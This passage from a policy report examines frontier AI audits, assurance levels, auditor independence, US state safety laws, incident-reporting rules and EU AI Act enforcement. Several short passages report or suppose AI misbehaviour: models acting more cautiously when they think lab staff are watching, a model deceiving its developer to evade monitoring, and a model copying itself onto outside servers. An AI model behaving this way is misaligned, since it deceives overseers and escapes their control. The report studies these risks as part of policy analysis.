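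The argument for auditing the whole company is that an audit can be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the risk. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while an unreleased model, used only by staff, has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. A developer might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Or it might protect its public interface carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

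Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see and do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system, with filters on or off; read its reasoning and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
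| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Study key systems more deeply; read safety documents, decision records and samples of training logs; interview staff from several teams | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect the inner workings of every model; examine any decision; monitor training and releases continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
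| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check hardware and tamper-evident records; inspect sites without warning; use several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels support different conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out any hidden training run above an agreed size, provided the company wasn't tampering with the monitoring.

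AAL-4 draws on arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an AI safety agreement, with each side assuming the other was trying to cheat. Auditors might even take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

Illinois's audit doesn't fully match any level on this scale. Its auditor may read unredacted safety documents and assess internal controls, which resembles AAL-2, but doesn't have to use the model, which is part of even AAL-1. The audit is also yearly, so a developer may release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues think a yearly review suits things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would add a separate review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for anything that changes from day to day.

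They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if investment came quickly. METR's pilot with four companies that spring was a partial step towards AAL-2 because it included access to internal information. The two highest levels depend on methods that researchers are still developing.

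More access to the model won't solve every problem for auditors either. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, said frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the person to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but they are harder for an auditor to spot in newer models, which no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. This problem doesn't arise when a compliance auditor reads old emails.

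### The developer pays the auditor

SB 315's bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result remove the most blatant conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick a different one the next year. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient about what counts as material.

Financial auditing has long had the problem of auditors depending on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of the consequences. The problem could be worse in frontier AI because there are only a handful of large developers, so a specialist auditor could easily depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

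The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* places some trust in auditors' concern for their reputations. Its example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. This isn't very reassuring, since the risk of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues propose firmer protections. Auditors would have to spread their revenue across clients and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. SB 315 contains none of this, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report.

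A developer could fix part of the problem voluntarily by letting someone other than its managers choose the auditor. Anthropic has done something similar for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, has had the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. SB 315 would not stop a company from using the same arrangement for its yearly audit.

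Auditors with no financial conflict of interest can still lose their independence by growing close to the staff they audit. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the lawyer Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Illinois's auditors may also have to work in the developer's offices, but visiting once a year carries less of this risk than working there permanently.

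### Keeping secrets without blinding the auditor

Developers have good reasons to worry about what an auditor might see. Internal documents may explain how the company protects its model weights or which questions about weapons its model can answer. An auditor who works for several developers might also reveal one company's ideas to another, even without meaning to.

Other industries manage similar risks when one company considers buying another. A "clean team" often reads the sensitive documents and stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI, along with monitored laptops and professional penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an outsider run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that weren't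 in commercial use.

The security rules in SB 315 could easily make an audit worse. A reluctant company might put two auditors in a locked room with ten thousand pages and forbid them to take notes. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. SB 315 grants access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews. An auditor probably couldn't judge whether a safety chief has real power from an organisation chart alone.

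The Act also has no procedure for settling disputes about access. If a developer insists that a document isn't reasonably necessary, the auditor can describe the refusal in its report or decline to sign, but it risks losing the client either way. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to resolve such disputes quickly. They also say that when a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors already do in some circumstances.

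Redactions also limit what the state learns. The attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the redacted report, and if they ask for more access, the developer may still make any redactions the Act permits. State officials may therefore never see the full findings unless the attorney general obtains them another way, such as through a lawsuit. Illinois could have let officials read the whole report in confidence, especially since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests.

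### Finding enough auditors

Trade groups that opposed SB 315 said its audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about a California bill to register AI auditors. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

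SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko found that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Industry guidance doesn't fill the gap, since the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments leaves out regulatory compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

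Qualified people are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expect that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments at the end of 2025 and found that these focused on what models can do and paid little attention to how companies manage risk. Many of the specialists who know frontier models best have therefore had little practice at the kind of work Illinois requires.

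Supporters of the law reply that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the mandate will create demand for auditors. This addresses the shortage of auditors better than the lack of standards. Firms will train staff if they expect paying customers, but if each auditor invents its own methods for the first round, one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

California is trying to set standards for AI auditors and increase their supply. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether these organizations employ people with enough technical skill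 and are free from control by the companies they assess. The auditors may charge those companies market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a legal incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

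The second law, AB 1405, regulates who may sell audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the new requirements, and the state accountancy board will investigate complaints against them.

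California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and the registry may not open until a year later. So developers choosing their first auditors for Illinois may have no official list and very little official guidance.

Virginia is further behind. HB 797, which Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026, only orders a study. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider whether the state should develop a framework for verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the much stronger original bill as a "broad, mandatory third-party artificial intelligence (AI) verification regime". The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study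 goes as intended.

No state will require an AI audit in 2027, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that it would be "the year of the AI audit". Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, and those audits may provide some early practice.

Several organisations already do related work. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work before the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have expertise in frontier models, while UL Solutions, whose staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has experience in product-safety testing. Latham & Watkins suggest that cybersecurity auditors could also learn the work in time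 for 2028. In the first Illinois audits, established audit firms will probably sign the reports and use safety researchers as subcontractors.

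## What must developers report, when and to whom?

California's reporting duties already apply, and New York's and most of Illinois's begin in January 2027. These duties cover the developer's framework, each model's release and use inside the company, and any serious incident.

Starting in 2027, a large developer must also register in New York and Illinois by filing a statement that lists its owners and contacts for officials. Each state can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

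### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address. Several concern decisions about a particular model: which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply, how it reviews both before release, and how it uses outside assessors. Others cover the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks from internal use, including a model evading the company's oversight. The rest deal with technical standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

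The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A vague framework can therefore meet the requirement.

New York's wording is a little stronger. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thought the change from California's "approaches" to "handles" might make no practical difference. The words "in detail" could matter more, because New York's regulator can write rules and might use them to set a minimum level of detail.

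*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The law had been in force for more than ten months by then, so companies wrote their first frameworks before this was settled.

California, Illinois and New York all require a company to publish its framework on its website and review it every year. The company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It may redact the framework on the same grounds as Illinois audit reports, such as trade secrets and national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the three states requires the company to send that text to officials.

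### New documents beside old policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Anthropic acknowledges that much of it grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy it has had since 2023. That policy continues as a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

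OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's duty began. It kept its existing Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI (2026)). The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific laws. It is both OpenAI's framework for California and the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

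This separation has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy doesn't carry the same penalty. The company can also openly weaken or drop such a promise without having to publish a justification within 30 days. It still can't make materially false statements, in the policy or elsewhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

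Anthropic argued that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is a fair description of commitments in the compliance framework, but much less so of those that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate, since a company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise would probably make fewer of them. But readers need to know which document they are looking at, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub makes the difference easy to miss by putting both under one heading.

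OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much judgement a detailed document can leave to the company. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of three kinds of risk. At the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But deciding whether a model has reached a tier involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider could check that OpenAI made such a judgement, but would find it hard to show that the judgement broke the framework.

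Some of the document's wording is also narrower than California's. The statute requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general. OpenAI applies its assessment process to internal models "in some cases", for risks that come from getting round oversight. Its description of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but leaves out the serious injuries that also count under state law. (OpenAI introduces those figures with the word "including", so it may not mean to exclude injuries.)

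It is less clear how Google, Meta and xAI separate their legal duties from voluntary policy. All three had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect, and the law does not stop a company from using an old policy as its framework if it covers the ten topics. Adapting one might not take much work, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that the policies it studied already set capability thresholds and tied them to stronger security and safeguards, which California now requires companies to describe.

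xAI's policy had some precise parts before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that it put numbers on catastrophic misuse, with thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage, but set out no formal process for identifying risks. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily make xAI add one. The statute defines catastrophic risk itself and requires companies to explain how they assess it, but it doesn't tell them to search for dangers that nobody has listed.

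### The transparency report at release

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A small developer could meet these requirements with a one-page report that doesn't discuss the model's risks.

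Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put these summaries in the system card they would probably publish anyway. In Illinois, the summaries must also be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies. Developers can redact the summaries on the same grounds as the framework.

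These duties begin when a company makes a model available to others to use, modify, copy or build into other software. Giving METR access for a test or letting the company's own staff use the model doesn't count. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

### Summaries of the risks from internal use

The main safeguard for internal models is a confidential summary of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, large developers must send this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they have chosen another "reasonable schedule." In New York and Illinois, developers can use a different schedule only if officials agree.

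Developers must summarise "any assessment", but the law doesn't specify how often they must carry one out or what the summary must contain. A developer that assessed its internal models thoroughly every month would have much more to report than one that assessed them briefly once a year. The framework should at least show how the company handles internal risks, so officials can compare the summaries they receive with what the company promised.

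Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where companies submit these summaries. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the law doesn't require that report to cover internal use. The public may therefore never learn what the summaries contain.

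### When an incident counts

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury, or
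- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The statutes require a loss of control to cause death or injury before it is reportable, which is easy to overlook. Gluck's comparison, for example, also counts loss of property, which isn't in the statutes.

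The EU's Code of Practice has a wider list and sets deadlines by the type of harm. Companies that sign must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

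### A theft of model weights, day by day

Suppose a large developer discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The developer operates in all three states, sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code.

Nobody has been hurt, so the theft isn't a critical safety incident and the developer doesn't have to report it under any of the three state laws. Under the Code, the developer must tell the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. European officials could therefore learn of a theft from a San Francisco company without California officials ever hearing about it.

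At noon on Thursday 11 March, the developer's investigators find messages suggesting that the thief used the model to make a toxic gas, which put two people in hospital. Because the theft appears to have resulted in injury, the state deadlines start.

New York and Illinois give the developer 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it must report by noon on Sunday 14 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline there is Friday 26 March. If the developer took four more days to confirm the link to the gas, it might argue that it only discovered the incident on 15 March and had until 30 March. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois leaves less room for that argument.

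Suppose the messages also show that the thief plans to release more gas at the weekend. All three states require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must therefore alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on Friday 12 March. This warning doesn't have to go to the office that receives ordinary incident reports, so a careful developer would also file the ordinary report.

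| Rule | Who receives the ordinary report | Theft on 1 March, nobody hurt | Injuries discovered on 11 March | More attacks imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | No report due | 26 March | Suitable authority by noon, 12 March |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | No report due | Noon, 14 March | Suitable authority by noon, 12 March |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No report due | Noon, 14 March | Suitable authority by noon, 12 March |
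| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 6 March | 26 March; 21 March if someone died | No separate 24-hour deadline |

Whether the 24-hour duty applies depends on the order of events. If the investigators had found the plan on 2 March, before the thief had hurt anyone, the duty wouldn't have applied, because it covers only imminent danger from a critical safety incident and the theft wasn't one yet. The rule is strange in requiring an urgent warning about a second attack but not about the first, though almost any company would call the FBI anyway.

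### Serious events that nobody has to report

Other alarming events could go unreported. Suppose a model copied itself onto servers outside the company and ran there for a week. If nobody was injured, the developer would have to report the incident only if the model had deceived the company in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Financial damage wouldn't require a report unless it exceeded $1 billion and occurred in one of the ways listed in the definition of catastrophic risk.

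The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem. If nobody was hurt, the main question under California law would be whether the models had also deceived OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues list unauthorised access to outside databases among the serious risks that emerged during SB 53's first year, and expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. They conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents".

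With a broader definition, officials could receive hundreds of reports about minor bugs and miss an important one. The definition would also take time to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points to a law on cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

Theft of weights, at least, seems easy to add to the incidents developers must report. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) counted any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. Anthropic would have to file these reports itself, so its willingness to accept the rule makes it hard to argue that the rule is unworkable.

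Under another exception, which has received less attention, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A contract that required secrecy could therefore keep a developer from reporting an incident on a military project to state officials, even if someone had died.

### From the company's incident desk to the state's

The company does the first triage. OpenAI learns of possible incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. It then uses its internal response plan to determine whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, and OpenAI analyses each incident to see whether it must report it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI may therefore fully investigate a near miss without officials hearing of it.

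An incident report to California can be short. It must include the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The law doesn't require the company to explain the cause, rate the severity or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The company may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't tell it how to rank them and gives it no express power to demand more information. Ziosi and colleagues list triage, like the level of detail in frameworks, among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. (One of the writers has since joined the office, and another has joined Anthropic.)

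The reports are exempt from public-records requests, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The public gets a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, which California must produce from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify the company involved, so officials may feel they have to keep the yearly report vague.

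Small frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A small company that concealed a fatal incident might face other legal trouble, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under these provisions.

### Employees as a second source

Because companies decide what to report, officials may depend on employees to tell them what is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

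SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

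If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. Staff outside the safety and security teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is less useful to an engineer who has seen something dangerous but lawful, because it mainly protects people who report legal violations.

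Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar protections and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients. Gluck points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

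In the example of the stolen weights, a security engineer might learn on 2 March that the thief was planning an attack. The company would have no duty under state law to report the theft. But SB 53 would protect the engineer for going to the attorney general if they reasonably believed that the company's handling of the theft created a substantial danger of a catastrophe. If they expected the gas to hurt only a dozen people, the danger would fall well short of a catastrophic risk, and they would need another law's protection.

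## How have developers answered European enforcement?

California and New York can fine a developer but can't test its models. The European Commission has the legal authority to do both, but by early December 2026 its public enforcement against the largest developers consisted of written questions. Most of the companies had decided long before then how they would answer.

### Signing, half-signing and refusing

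When the Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model could sign the whole Code, sign only some of its three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), or sign nothing and show in its own way that it complied with the AI Act. The Act imposed the same duties in each case.

OpenAI said early that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The French developer Mistral also agreed to sign, although it had just joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Google and Anthropic had not announced a position by mid-July, but both had signed by 1 August. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*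 (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM.

Meta rejected the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty, demanded more than the AI Act, and could slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies.

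The complaint that the Code goes further than the Act has some merit. For example, the Code's rule on outside evaluators is much more specific than anything in the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign also creates uncertainty. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out that Meta has to work out how to comply on its own, while the Commission uses the Code as its benchmark.

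xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore accepted outside evaluation and deadlines for reporting incidents, and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and documentation. For xAI, at least, safety testing wasn't the sticking point.

The list of signatories has changed little since. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and xAI, which had signed only part of it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still on the list, and Meta was still absent. At least one small signatory, Accexible, was on the list in April but not in September.

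The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies seriously follow the safety chapter. Only providers of the most advanced models need it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes signing it optional for everyone else. Many of the 21 signatories are small companies that may never train a model with systemic risk.

### What a signature is worth

In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust. Lawfare explained that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories also expected smaller fines, and the AI Office accepted that they would need time to implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

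If officials ask how outsiders test a company's models for the risk of cyberattacks, a company that signed the Code can show that it followed the Code or qualified for an exemption. A company that didn't sign must first persuade officials that its own method is good enough for the Act, and then show that it followed that method. However, signing gives officials a checklist, which makes a company's failures easier to find.

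So far, signing hasn't protected companies after something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed everything, and they are the two companies the Commission is reportedly preparing to formally investigate. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) names Meta alongside them as a company whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but no reports of a planned investigation into Meta have followed. Differences between the incidents may explain this.

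The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" seems too strong, since Meta has refused to sign for more than a year without any announced penalty. But the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026, and its promise to ask more questions of companies that refuse does pressure them.

### The powers that took effect in August 2026

The AI Office acts for the Commission, which takes the formal decisions. Since 2 August it has had these powers over providers of general-purpose models:

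| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to test it | When the information isn't enough, or its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Make a company comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk |
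| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market, for example | When serious damage is an urgent risk and there appears to be a violation |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a violation was intentional or negligent, after the company has had a chance to reply |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of testing. Suppose a company says that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, and officials doubt it. The Commission would issue a decision specifying what access it wants and by when. It could ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, up to the level that the company's own employees have. Where necessary, it could also make the company switch off logging so that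 the company couldn't see what the testers asked.

This is far more access than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and a European tester would answer to the Commission.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against conflicts of interest, but it could be awkward to apply because METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio know frontier models well largely because developers have let them test them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude anyone with a recent contract, so the Commission could decide that a group's experience outweighs its ties. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, without a separate selection process.

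Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes with evidence. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. A company therefore gains little by answering slowly to run out the time limit.

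### The price of not answering

Under Article 101, a company that has otherwise followed the Act can still be fined if it fails to comply with a request for information or supplies incorrect answers. The ceiling is 3%, the same as for other violations.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing to answer as for the violation an honest answer would reveal. This removes the advantage that a company with something to hide would have if refusing carried a smaller fine. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier for these companies. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million by Lawfare's figure and €600 million under Article 101.

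False answers are a particular problem because officials often have little other information to rely on. Fines cover negligence as well as deliberate deception, so a careless mistake in a table of test results could in principle lead to one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for answering requests, and to set up legal review and accuracy checks.

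A company that ignores a first request will probably get a second one before any fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the process this way, although Article 101 doesn't require a second request.

### Talking first

The AI Office would prefer not to use these powers if talking with companies is enough. Since August 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a company discuss how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they may intensify now that the formal powers apply.

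These dialogues are informal and separate from the Act's "structured dialogue", which the Commission can start before it demands access to a model or orders corrective measures. If a company offers commitments during a structured dialogue about corrective measures, the Commission can make the commitments legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

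In informal talks, engineers can explain an unfinished safety method without worrying that everything they say will become evidence, and officials can raise a problem before a model is released. But the public can't see what a company admitted or agreed to change.

The talks also worked least well with the larger providers, which matter most. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger ones were also reluctant to publish the summary of training data that the Act requires from every provider. At that point the office could not fine anyone for withholding information.

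### The letters of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated what it was. Some news reports give the date as 1 September because the Commission discussed the requests that day, but it had already confirmed them by 26 August.

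A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters. Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that more than 30 companies received copyright questions and that some developers of the most advanced models received separate security questions. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties under the Act, which may explain the slight difference between the two reports. These accounts do not show that officials questioned 30 companies about catastrophic risks.

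According to Virkkunen, the security questions covered:

- how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI,
- how much access they give to outside evaluators,
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The question about evaluators is especially useful because companies must explain what their outside testers were able to do, and the regulator can fine them for a misleading answer.

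Not every provider got a letter. Virkkunen said that the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers for months. The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Cooperation during the first year therefore seems to have spared some companies a formal demand.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they were among them. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported.

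The deadlines are not public either. Under the implementing regulation, a company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm its investigation. Nothing suggests that any company openly refused to answer. But the replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether companies answered fully or had their lawyers disclose as little as possible.

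### Questions about the summer's hacks

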